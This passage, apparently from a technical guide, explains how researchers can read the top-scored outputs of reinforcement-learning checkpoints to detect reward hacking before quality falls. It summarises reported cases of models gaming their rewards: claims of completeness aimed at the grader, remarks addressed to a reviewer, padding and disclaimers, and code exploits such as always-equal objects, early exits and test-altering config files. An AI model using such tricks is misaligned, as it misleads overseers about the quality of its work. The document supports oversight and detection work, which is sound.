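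Taking the highest-reward output for each prompt is the safest default, because it covers every prompt and keeps the amount of reading constant throughout the run. If every output for a prompt is poor, though, the top one is only the least poor, so reviewers need its score to interpret it. A shortcut that earns a high reward can also hide one that earns less, because reviewers read only one output per prompt. Taking two or three outputs from some prompts helps with this. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits in which the developers took the three best sessions from each of 147 training environments, rebuilt the graded work from its edit history, and checked what that work did.

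### When scores tie

Ties are common, especially when a language model gives the scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate answers one at a time, and compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers. On a ten-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge rated the preferred answer higher in 61% of pairs and at least as high in 88%, so the two answers tied in 27%. Pass/fail tests can produce even more ties. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines what it calls reward saturation, where all the outputs for a prompt receive the same high reward.

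When several outputs tie for the highest reward, the simplest approach is to pick one at random and record the random seed so that others can repeat the draw. Taking the shortest output, or the first in the file, could introduce a pattern unrelated to the reward. The team should also record how many outputs tied, because "best of 32" means little when 25 outputs share the top reward.

A judge can also provide a finer score. Girrbach and colleagues average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so an answer might get 8.4 instead of 8. If training used the whole-number rating, the finer score should be used only to break ties, because the policy never earned reward for the extra 0.4.

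With pass/fail rewards, choosing which prompts to read may be more useful. The simplest version of GRPO reinforces a passing output with a weight of 1 minus the pass rate for that prompt. If one output in 32 passes, its weight is 0.97, and if 31 pass, each has a weight of 0.03. A hack that is the only pass on its prompt therefore receives about 31 times as much reinforcement as one among 31 passes.

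*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a limited budget of expensive checks first to the groups with the fewest passes. Two alternative methods with the same budget also reduced hacking, but they ended about 6 to 12 points lower in held-out accuracy. Li and colleagues used the checks to correct rewards during training, so their experiments don't establish the best order for people to read samples in. But an undetected hack does the most damage when it is the only pass in its group, which seems a good enough reason to read lone passes first.

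A large tie can be a clue because, according to *Avalon-M1*, when many sessions get exactly the same score, that score is usually what an agent can earn by giving the same answer every time.

### Using one version of the reward

The same version of the reward has to score every checkpoint. Otherwise an output might reach the top at step 600 because the judge changed, and a steady average score would not rule this out. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 compared the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts under different instructions. Telling the judge to put accuracy first moved the average by half a point out of 100 but changed the result (win, loss or tie) on 27% of prompts. In a separate test, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the average by 0.2 points and changed 38% of results.

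Much of this is noise. When Yorke reran the default setup unchanged, 21% of results differed, even with a pinned model version and a temperature of zero. A team that has to replace its judge should therefore run the old judge twice on the same outputs and check whether the new judge's results differ from the old judge's more than the old judge's two runs differ from each other.

The reward version includes the judge model, its instructions, the criteria, the temperature, and the code that extracts a score from the judge's reply. Teams sometimes patch the reward during a run, perhaps because reviewers found a shortcut. They then need to rescore the outputs of earlier checkpoints with the new version, which they can do only if they saved all 1,920 texts and not just the highest-scoring ones. They should also keep the original scores, because those shaped the policy at the time.

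### Removing lucky winners

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to score the same answers 50 times each. About 45% of the variance in scores was noise from the judge, and a single score on a ten-point scale had a margin of error of roughly ±1.2 points.

The top outputs score highest partly by luck, as in Gao and colleagues' analysis of noisy proxies. If noise makes up 45% of the variance in scores and the scores are normally distributed, luck accounts for 45% of the top output's average lead. Averaging four scores per output reduces that to 17%. Luck may matter more in practice, because Yagubyan's figures come from 29 different questions, and 32 answers to one prompt probably differ less in quality.

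Scoring all 1,920 outputs four times would take 7,680 judge calls. The team can use fewer calls by scoring every output once, keeping the best four for each prompt, and scoring each of those another four times. This adds 960 calls to the first 1,920. The team should choose the winner from the new scores alone, because the first scores were used to select these outputs and so will be too high on average.

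Having the judge score the outputs again usually lowers the scores of those that scored high by chance, while those that exploit a consistent bias keep their high scores. Re-scoring therefore leaves reviewers with more of the outputs they want to read.

### Control groups

Suppose 20 of the 60 top outputs end by remarking on how complete the answer is. Reviewers can't interpret that number until they know how often other outputs do the same. They need random outputs from the same checkpoint, and they also need top outputs from earlier checkpoints. The random outputs should come from the same prompts as the winners, so that a difference between the groups can't come from the tasks. Comparing all the groups gives four main patterns for a feature that is common at the top:

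| Random outputs now | Earlier top outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Rare | The reward favours a feature that is new or newly noticeable |
| Common | Rare | The feature has already spread through the policy |
| Rare | Common | The reward has favoured it all along, but it hasn't spread |
| Common | Common | The policy has written this way for some time |

The first two patterns deserve the quickest follow-up, although neither proves that the feature is a shortcut. Reviewers still need to test that by deleting the feature and scoring the output again.

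Rereading the earlier outputs is better than relying on old notes, because nobody at step 200 was looking for a sign that someone first noticed at step 600. A script should shuffle all the groups together before reading starts.

Other projects use related comparisons. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, people reviewed the solutions that automated detectors had flagged and spot-checked some unflagged ones for missed cases. *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes an automated system that compares successful trajectories with unsuccessful ones. Comparing high-scoring outputs with low-scoring ones can make a rewarded habit easier to spot, but measuring how common the habit is overall requires a random sample.

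### Refreshing the prompt set

A fixed set of prompts can reveal only the shortcuts that work on those prompts, which is its main weakness. Careful selection at the start doesn't solve this. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a training run in which developers screened the environments for exploits beforehand but still audited trajectories throughout, because the policy might find shortcuts the screening had missed.

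A reasonable compromise is to keep 40 prompts as a core and draw 20 new ones from the training pool for each review. Over ten reviews, this covers 240 prompts, compared with 60 if the set never changes. If ten tasks in a pool of 1,000 have flaws, the chance of including at least one of them rises from 46% to 94%. The real benefit is smaller, since a new prompt may be drawn before the policy has learned to exploit its flaw.

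Only the core prompts give a clean comparison between checkpoints. If a new prompt produces something odd, the team can run that prompt on any earlier checkpoints it saved.

A core prompt also stops being useful once all 32 of its outputs get the maximum score, because ranking can no longer separate them. The team should replace such prompts a few at a time and use the old and new ones together for at least one review, so that it can distinguish the effect of the new prompts from a change in the policy.

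### The cost of one checkpoint

Reading the best output for each of 60 prompts takes three hours at three minutes per output. Another 20 random outputs and 20 top outputs from earlier checkpoints add two hours. That makes five hours per checkpoint and 50 hours for ten checkpoints, or twice that if two people read everything. Three minutes is realistic for about a page of text. If an agent's trajectory takes 20 minutes to follow, reading just the best one for each prompt takes 20 hours.

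In the worked example, where the shortcut appears in 1% of outputs, the team would expect five or six of the 60 winners to contain it and would have a 93% chance of seeing it at least three times. With 60 random outputs, that chance would be 2%.

Sixty outputs are less useful for measuring change. A rise from 3 in 60 to 9 in 60 could well be chance (p = 0.13 on Fisher's exact test), but a rise from 3 to 12 probably isn't (p = 0.02). The second result is weaker evidence if reviewers were watching for dozens of features, because one or two would probably rise that much by chance.

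*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends logging every rollout with its full trajectory, the separate components of its reward, and flags for particular behaviours. People can then investigate new questions about old runs without repeating them. The reviewers' sheet can be much shorter. In the invented example below, a script fills in the first eight rows and hides them until the reviewer has finished.

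| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Output code | R-0417 |
| Checkpoint | Step 400 |
| Prompt | P-23, medical advice, held-out, core set |
| Group | Best of 32 |
| Reward version | Judge 3, criteria 2 |
| First score, then mean of four new scores | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Reward components | Accuracy 0.84, completeness 0.96 |
| Outputs tied for first place | 2 |
| Signs seen | Last line declares that the answer covers everything |
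| Is the work sound? | Partly: leaves out a drug interaction |
| Anything new or odd | Same closing line as R-0409 |
| Reviewer and reading time | Reviewer B, 3 minutes |

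## Which signs come before the gold metric falls?

To fill in the "signs seen" row on that sheet, a reviewer needs some idea of which changes tend to appear while quality is still rising. There is little evidence on timing because few studies tracked both a sign and a gold metric through the same run, which is needed to measure lead time. Many only describe what reward hacking looks like by the end of a run. None of the studies below reports having people read the top-scored outputs of successive checkpoints. Their step counts show when a sign existed or when software detected it, and a human reader might notice it later.

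### Shortcuts that researchers planted

CHERRL, the environment with a known fault in its reward, comes closest to a controlled test. Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, and used the larger Qwen3.5-27B as both the clean judge and the judge that awards the bonus. They log the two judges' scores separately to track quality. Two of them also scored outputs from 24 training steps by hand. Their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the clean score is a usable but rough gold metric.

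Wang and colleagues used two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following detailed instructions) and HealthBench (answering health questions). In each run they rewarded one of four shortcuts: particular words, a fixed layout, a warm tone or self-praise. Six of the eight combinations led to reward hacking. The policy did not adopt the warm tone on VerInstruct or the fixed layout on HealthBench. They suspect that these shortcuts were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them in time.

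Deng and colleagues argue from their coding environments that the initial hacking rate does not determine when reward hacking sets in, because a policy that hardly hacks at first may find an exploit and quickly come to use it often.

The table lists the six hacked runs in order of onset. The last column gives the final score on a related benchmark, followed in brackets by the score from the same training without a bonus.

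| Tasks | Rewarded shortcut | Reference onset | Odds ratio | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 (47.4) |
| HealthBench | A stock closing phrase | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 (47.4) |
| VerInstruct | One family of words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 (47.4) |
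| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 (33.3) |

Every hacked run finished with a lower score than its counterpart trained without a bonus. The first two still finished slightly above the untrained model's 42.8, so those policies had improved at the task while learning the shortcut. Self-praise appeared last on both sets of tasks and coincided with the largest losses in score.

Wang and colleagues explain the wide range of onsets with an odds ratio. They looked at the first 60 steps, before any run had reached its onset, and counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5. They divided the odds of finding the shortcut in a good answer by the odds of finding it in any other answer. A ratio above 1 means the shortcut is more common in good answers. At a ratio of 0.53, a shortcut that appears in 10% of the other answers would appear in about 6% of the good ones.

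Runs with higher ratios generally reached onset earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across the six runs. The proposed mechanism is plausible. A shortcut that accompanies good answers gains from the legitimate part of the score, as harmless traits that rise with reward do, and also from the bonus. But with only six runs, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The highest ratios are also barely above 1, so the results mostly show that shortcuts found in poor answers reach onset late.

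Wang and colleagues say the pattern holds for other bonus sizes, but their figures don't support this across tasks. With the bonus at either 0.3 or 1.0, the three-part layout on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the closing phrase on HealthBench, but its onset came more than 180 steps later. If the pattern is real, it makes a reviewer's work harder, because the earliest shortcuts would be the ones that look most like good writing.

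After onset, most shortcuts spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the shortcut rate rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The closing phrase on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% prevalence between steps 93 and 111. The three-part layout was the exception and took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each pattern, it produced the words every time and self-praise in 95% of trials, but the layout in only 66%. Reviewers probably have more time when a shortcut is hard for the policy to produce.

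The layout run also contains a hint that the highest-scoring outputs can show a hack before its reference onset. The layout had reached 20% of the high-scoring outputs by step 171, so someone reading only those outputs could have seen it about 130 steps before the reference onset at step 301. Prevalence had already passed its lowest threshold by then, so the delay must have come from the reward gap, which depends on all outputs. The closing phrase on HealthBench gave no early warning, because it reached 20% at step 93, two steps after its onset.

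Even 130 steps may be an overestimate. The layouts were counted by matching a text pattern, but a judge awards the bonus, so some of the counted layouts may not have earned it.

Wang and colleagues say that in a typical run, the proxy reward keeps climbing after the onset while the clean reward falls or levels off. By that description, at least 15% of high-scoring outputs already contained the shortcut when the clean reward stopped improving. However, they don't list the step at which the clean reward peaked in each run, so their results don't give a lead time as defined here.

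CHERRL alone also cannot prove that top-scored outputs give early warning, because its definition of onset requires the shortcut to be fairly common among high-scoring outputs.

### Signs on both sides of the gold peak

Beigi and colleagues report when several signs appeared and when the gold score peaked. In their main experiment, they trained the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on 3,200 competition programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set, and the gold score was the share it passed in the complete set. A program could also exploit the proxy tests by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting early, or adding a configuration file that changes how the tests run.

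The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of outputs were hacks, meaning they scored at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and below 0.1 on the gold tests.

Many solutions were neither hacks nor fully correct. Beigi and colleagues call a solution narrow-honest if it scores at least 0.8 on the proxy tests but only between 0.1 and 0.8 on the gold tests. For example, a sorting program might handle the short lists in the proxy tests but fail on lists with repeated values. Narrow-honest solutions became more common as fully correct ones declined, before open hacking became widespread. They probably explain much of the early fall in gold passes, since the hack rate didn't settle above 25% until about step 164. A rise in narrow-honest solutions is therefore a warning sign of open hacking, but the gold metric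 may already be falling because of them by then.

To see what the policy had learned before it began hacking often, the researchers gave every checkpoint the same problems with finished solutions. They asked whether each solution solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether it could pass those tests and still fail the task. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the replies from 0 to 5. The next table compares the results with the gold metric's peak.

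| Step (approximate) | Event | Distance from the gold peak |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | The policy can assess whether a solution is correct | 73 steps before |
| 47 | It can predict what the proxy tests accept | 53 steps before |
| 100 | Gold passes peak | – |
| 103 | It can explain how to exploit the tests | 3 steps after |
| 124 | A combined score of all three abilities passes 0.35 | 24 steps after |
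| 164 | Sustained hacking begins | 64 steps after |

All three abilities appeared before sustained hacking, as Beigi and colleagues stress, but the timing relative to the gold peak is less encouraging. Two of the abilities came well before the peak, but any model might acquire those as it gets better at programming. The third, explaining an exploit, is much more specific to hacking, and it appeared at about the same time as the peak.

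The combined score is the share of known hacks for which a checkpoint gives strong replies to all three questions. It predicts later hacking well. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of outputs were hacks, the hack rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with a low score and 37% for those with a high score. Checkpoints with hack rates already at 15 to 30% but a low score reached only 25%. In a later experiment, the researchers patched two of the three weaknesses after a policy had already started hacking. The policy's ability to explain the remaining exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did.

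These forecasts are of future hacking, not of the gold metric's peak, and they come from an environment where the researchers knew every exploit. A high combined score also doesn't mean the policy is hacking now. When the researchers switched a hacking policy to the gold reward, hacks fell to 3% of outputs, but the combined score stayed at about 0.73.

Reading rollouts would also reveal less than these questions did, because about a third of the exploit mechanisms the policy could explain when asked were missing from its written reasoning.

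The policy's reasoning about hacks also changes during training. On a fixed set of hacks, the share of reasoning in which the policy defended the hack as a correct solution fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share in which it admitted the output was wrong rose from 11% to 74%. In one illustrative sorting task, the policy returned the always-equal object as early as step 40 and explained it as a way to ensure equality with the target. Searching the top-scored outputs for admissions of cheating would have missed this hack, but a reviewer who read the code could have caught it 60 steps before the gold peak. This one example doesn't show how common such hacks were by step 40.

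### Remarks addressed to the grader

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, during reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, a commercial model, the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. The habit had started on training tasks whose prompts mentioned a reviewer, then spread to tasks that didn't mention one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to its answers to exploit a reward that Anthropic had meant to encourage honesty.

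Anthropic treated both habits as signs of reward hacking and rolled back three days of training, to a checkpoint that predated them. The model must therefore have picked them up within those three days. Anthropic also changed the training environments so that the model wouldn't learn them again.

Anthropic doesn't say how it found the signs, how common they were, or whether any measure of quality had begun to fall. Staff may have read outputs, or an automated classifier may have flagged them. The company had been building such tools since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it detected only late in training. The episode is good evidence that signs visible in the text can appear in a large production run early enough for the developer to act on them, but not that they appeared first in the top-scored outputs.

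The notes were suspicious because they had spread to tasks where they made no sense. A team can check for this by including prompts in its fixed set that mention no reviewer, grader or test, and seeing whether the outputs address one anyway.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a much more blatant version in a model that first imitated a larger model's answers and then went through reinforcement learning against a judge on science questions. By step 600 of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for mentioning the grading criteria or describing their own correctness, structure or length. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the model wrote that its answer covered the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. Another model actually wrote out formulas, and its answer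 got 0.648.

The researchers then told the same judge not to credit such claims and had it regrade the flagged answers. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404, an average loss of nearly 0.57 per flagged answer. Some of that drop may come from stricter grading in general, which can't be ruled out because the unflagged answers kept their old scores and were not regraded.

These remarks became steadily more common during training, but the study doesn't identify a point at which quality fell, so their lead time is unknown. The habit may also have begun before reinforcement learning, because the smaller model was trained to imitate answers that the larger one wrote after seeing the grading criteria.

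### Padding, missing parts and length

Piling on caveats is a form of padding, and padding doesn't always make an answer longer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered, and the researchers could calculate the true reward of every rollout. One of their faulty proxies checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so the model lost no reward for citing irrelevant ones as well.

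Over 150 steps, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in a repeat. In both, the count diverged from the other runs within the first third of training. Responses shortened from 65 to 57 words and from 68 to 58, much as they did in runs trained on the true reward, so a chart of response length would have shown nothing unusual. The true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 in the first run and 0.639 in the repeat, whereas training on the true reward raised it to 0.838 and 0.905.

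Reviewers could thus have counted the padding by about step 50, but the paper doesn't report when the true reward peaked, so the lead time is again unknown. The amount of padding is also a poor measure of harm. In ten further runs with different software and models, the citation count always rose, but the loss of true reward (relative to training on the true reward) ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original pair.

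Other shortcuts leave something out of the response. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge. Every 25 steps, they compared its verdicts on 300 fixed prompts with those of three stronger models. Among the criteria that had newly earned credit since the previous checkpoint, they calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected.

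On medical questions, this share climbed from 39% to 65%. The model's score on HealthBench, which the researchers used as an independent check, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Undeserved credit was therefore already common 150 steps or more before the peak. But undeserved credit alone doesn't predict a fall. When the researchers trained with a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising until training ended.

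*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar check, run every 20 steps, that counts all undeserved credits rather than only new ones. This check should react more slowly because credits from early in training dilute the recent ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In about a third of them, the answer met only some of a criterion's requirements, such as naming the right drug but not the dose. These answers are the written equivalent of narrow-honest programs. The mix of causes barely changed over training, so a reviewer looking for a new kind of error would have found none. The reviewer would have had to count errors to see that the old kinds were becoming more frequent.

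Answers also became longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. A stronger training judge did not prevent a loss of quality. On medical questions, judges using the criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the criteria preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and especially less concise. The researchers suggest that one reason is that about 90% of the weight in their criteria rewards an answer for including something. Boilerplate disclaimers can earn credit in the same way.

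Growing length was part of the problem there, but it may not be elsewhere. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that answers to legal and financial questions grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900 under every judge tested. The researchers can't tell whether the added text is useful elaboration or exploitation. DeepSeek's researchers linked their R1 model's increasingly long reasoning to its success on harder problems.

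Length can also fall for good or bad reasons. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), median length fell during training even when the rewards were free of errors, perhaps because shorter answers were more likely to finish within the limit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), length fell almost to zero under ordinary GRPO as the policy learned to answer without reasoning. When the researchers used their own reward without its length penalty, length grew without limit. A change in length is therefore little more than a reason to check what the policy has added or dropped.

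### One template for unrelated prompts

Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised summaries shared one template, and CHERRL's three-part layout is another template. But people usually notice a template only when they read many outputs together, because each output can look fine by itself.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measures whether reasoning responds to its prompt in agents that reason before they act. The method calculates the probability the policy assigns to a piece of reasoning under each prompt in the batch. Reasoning that responds to its prompt should be most probable under that prompt, so the method guesses that the prompt with the highest probability is the source. If the policy writes the same reasoning for every prompt, the guess is right only by chance, or 1.6% of the time with 64 prompts. One version of the measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with final task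 performance. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, because a policy can phrase one template in many ways.

Reviewers could try the same thing by hand. They could separate ten top-scored outputs from their prompts and try to match them up again. They may have to ignore names and numbers copied from the prompts, since those details would give the answers away.

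A template isn't necessarily a hack. *RAGEN-2* traces the spread of templates to prompts on which all attempts get nearly the same reward. The reward then hardly influences the update, so penalties that treat every prompt alike mostly determine it. A template that spreads this way doesn't raise the reward, and rescoring an output with the template removed would show that.

The policy may also have been repetitive from the start. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two model families that went through the same three training stages and finds that they lost variety at different stages. One family's outputs were already at their least varied before reinforcement learning, which then made them more varied on most tasks. Reviewers can check whether the repetition was already there by reading the starting model's outputs for the same prompts.

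### The signs in order

The next table lists the signs roughly from earliest to latest, with those of unknown timing at the end. Only Beigi et al. and Mahmoud et al. report when the gold metric peaked, so most lead-time entries are incomplete.

| Sign | Evidence | Lead time | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow solutions and partly met criteria | Mahmoud and colleagues: undeserved share of new credits rose from 39% to 65%. Beigi and colleagues: narrow programs rose before open hacking | 150 steps or more for the first undeserved credits; not measured for narrow programs | An honest attempt at a hard task, or an ordinary bug |
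| Padding with citations or caveats | Arunkumar and colleagues: clear within the first 50 of 150 steps. Anthropic: piled-up disclaimers | Not measured | The question needs more evidence or more caution |
| Repeated words and closing phrases | Wang and colleagues: onsets at steps 68 to 116 in CHERRL | Not measured, but quality reportedly stalled or fell after onset | Ordinary politeness, or wording that the prompt invites |
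| Reasoning about how to exploit the tests | Beigi and colleagues: step 103 when asked directly | About −3 steps | The policy is pointing out a faulty test, not using it |
| Remarks addressed to the grader | Anthropic: notes to "the reviewer". *OPD Before RL*: 75.2% of answers at step 600. Self-praise in CHERRL: onsets at steps 460 and 478 | Not measured | The prompt mentions a reviewer, or the policy learned the habit from example answers |
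| One template across unrelated prompts | Three-part layout in CHERRL: onset at step 301. *RAGEN-2*: reasoning that ignores the prompt | Not measured | The tasks call for one format, or the starting model already wrote this way |
| Growing length | *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*: length roughly doubled under every judge | Not measured | Harder problems that need more work |

The order is tentative, because steps from different runs aren't comparable. Step 100 might be late in a short run with a high learning rate and early in a long one. Comparisons within one study are safer. In CHERRL, with the same model and bonus, phrases increased sharply hundreds of steps before self-praise did. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the policy was using an exploit on at least one task about 60 steps before it could reliably explain an exploit.

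The earliest signs also tend to be the easiest to dismiss. A program that misses an unusual case, or an answer that ends with a friendly phrase, doesn't by itself prove reward hacking, because healthy runs contain many of both. A statement to the grader that the answer meets the criteria is hard to explain away, but a team that waits for one may find it only after quality has started to fall. Early in a run, reviewers therefore have to rely on counts. They can learn more from seeing that 12 of the 60 top outputs contain a partly met criterion, up from 3, than from arguing over whether any one of the 12 was an honest mistake.

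The follow-up test also depends on the sign. A reviewer can test phrases, remarks to the grader and surplus citations by deleting them and scoring the output again, because the rest of the answer can stand without them. This doesn't work for narrow solutions, where the problem is something missing, so the reviewer has to run the program on inputs that the proxy tests don't cover, or check each part of a compound criterion separately. That takes longer than the three minutes allowed for reading an output, so a team that wants to catch the earliest sign in the table has to set aside more time.

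## How often should reviewers look?

Longer reviews also delay the team's decision, and training usually continues while people read. A sign gives useful warning only if

time between reviews + time to read and decide < lead time

with everything measured in training steps. The lead time here is what the sign would give if somebody noticed it at once. In the worst case it becomes visible just after a review. Nobody can then see it until the next one, and the reviewers still have to read the outputs and agree on what to do.

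Training can advance many steps while reviewers read a checkpoint's outputs. Deng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model 110 times in one of their coding environments. On average, those runs lasted about 190 steps and used 49 GPU-hours on four GPUs, so a step took just under four minutes. Training would therefore advance about 80 steps during a five-hour review. If a checkpoint arrived on a Friday evening and nobody opened it until Monday, the whole run would already be over.

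Steps take longer for larger models, so fewer of them pass during a review of the same length. A team can also pause training while people read, though this leaves hardware idle. Time spent waiting for a decision adds to the delay, so a five-hour review followed by a two-day wait takes 53 hours in total. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026, its automated checks were flagging training environments faster than staff could fix them or filter them out, and each flag needed a person's decision.

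### How quickly a shortcut can spread

Nobody knows the lead time in advance, but a simple growth model gives a sense of scale. Let q be a shortcut's prevalence, and suppose its log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), rise by a constant s at every step:

ln(q_t/(1 − q_t)) = ln(q_0/(1 − q_0)) + s·t

Exponential reweighting produces this pattern when a shortcut has a fixed reward advantage. The log-odds of the shortcut rise by a constant amount, s, at each step. They are −4.6 at a prevalence of 1% and zero at 50%, so the rise from 1% to 50% takes 4.6/s steps.

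CHERRL provides some values of s, measured among high-scoring outputs. Wang and colleagues report a rise of at least 40% in 100 steps for most hacked runs. If that means going from 20% to 60%, s is about 0.018, and the rise from 1% to 50% takes about 255 steps. The closing phrase on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, which gives an s of 0.10. The three-part layout took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, so its s was about 0.004.

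Some shortcuts spread even faster. Deng and colleagues recorded hacking at every step of their runs, but they plot the curves without stating how long hacking took to rise from the first cases to half of all outputs. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post by Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement learning runs, reports the time this took in its own runs. Prime Intellect trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on short writing tasks and secretly rewarded one irrelevant word. When the task was a story about an ancient forest and the word was "midnight", the share of stories containing it rose from 1.56% to 50% in 18 steps, an s of about 0.23. On more structured tasks, "silver" went from almost never appearing to appearing in half of all outputs in about 20 steps.

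The next table shows the longest safe interval for each rate if the team has to decide before the shortcut reaches 50%. A full review takes 80 steps, as in the example above. A short review covers a quarter as many outputs and takes 20 steps.

| s | Shortcut that grew at about this rate | Steps from 1% to 50% | Longest interval with full reviews | Longest interval with short reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
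| 0.004 | Three-part layout in CHERRL | 1,150 | 1,070 | 1,130 |
| 0.018 | Slower end of the other hacked runs in CHERRL | 255 | 175 | 235 |
| 0.10 | Closing phrase in CHERRL | 46 | None | 26 |
| 0.23 | "Midnight" in Prime Intellect's experiment | 20 | None | None |

"None" means that the review itself takes at least as long as the shortcut takes to spread, so reviewing more often doesn't help. The team has to read fewer outputs, read faster or pause training.

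A deadline of 50% is also generous, because quality can fall earlier. In Beigi and colleagues' coding experiment, the gold pass rate peaked near step 100, well before the share of hacks settled above a quarter of outputs. If quality starts to fall when a tenth of outputs are hacks, the time available is 2.4/s steps. For s = 0.018 that is 133 steps, and the longest interval with full reviews drops from 175 steps to 53.

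A constant s is a rough assumption, especially for rare shortcuts. In the forest stories, "ocean" started at 0.47% and "copper" at 0.31%, and both took about 45 steps to reach 50%. Their average growth rates were about half that of "midnight". "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training ended at step 100, so it grew at about a quarter of the rate of "midnight". Prime Intellect attributes the slower growth to an early search phase, in which the policy seldom writes the word and so is seldom rewarded for it. The starting figures are uncertain, though, because they would fit counts of only three, two and one in 640 stories.

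These slow starts fit the rich-get-richer dynamics described earlier. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) makes those dynamics exact in a simple model, where a policy chooses among a fixed set of strategies. Under plain gradient ascent, the logarithm of a strategy's weight changes at the rate w(r − R̄), where w is the strategy's share of outputs, r is its reward and R̄ is the average reward. For one shortcut competing with one honest strategy, the log-odds grow at 2δq(1 − q), where δ is the shortcut's reward advantage. Natural gradient ascent, which corrects for the way probabilities depend on the model's parameters, removes the factor w, so s is constant again.

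The difference between the two rules matters for a team that notices a shortcut late. Suppose the shortcut takes 255 steps to rise from 1% to 50% under both rules. With a constant s, 122 of those steps come after it reaches 10%, but under plain gradient ascent only 31 do. The number for a language model is probably somewhere in between. A team that extrapolates from a rate measured early in the rise can therefore greatly overestimate the time left.

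### How many outputs to read at each review

If reviewers sample from a group of outputs in which a fraction q use a shortcut, the probability that k randomly chosen outputs include at least one case is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

| Prevalence in the group | 15 outputs | 60 outputs | 300 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 54% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 79% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

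These are the probabilities that the outputs reviewers read include at least one case, but reviewers may still miss it. If they recognise only half of the cases they read, q in the formula must be halved. For 60 outputs and a prevalence of 5%, the probability of finding at least one case then falls from 95% to 78%.

A review that finds no reward hacking still limits how common it can be. If the prevalence is q, the chance that n outputs are all clean is (1 − q)^n. Setting that chance to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of roughly q = 3/n. The limit is therefore about 20% after 15 clean outputs, 5% after 60, and 1% after 300.

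The limit applies only to the group that reviewers sampled. If they find no shortcut in sixty best-of-32 winners, they can rule out one that appears in more than about 5% of winners, which is about half a percent of all outputs in the earlier worked example. But a trick that earns less reward than honest work could be common on hard prompts and never win. The limit also goes out of date, because a shortcut can spread after the review. One that goes undetected at 5% reaches half of the group 164 steps later if s is 0.018, and 29 steps later if s is 0.10.

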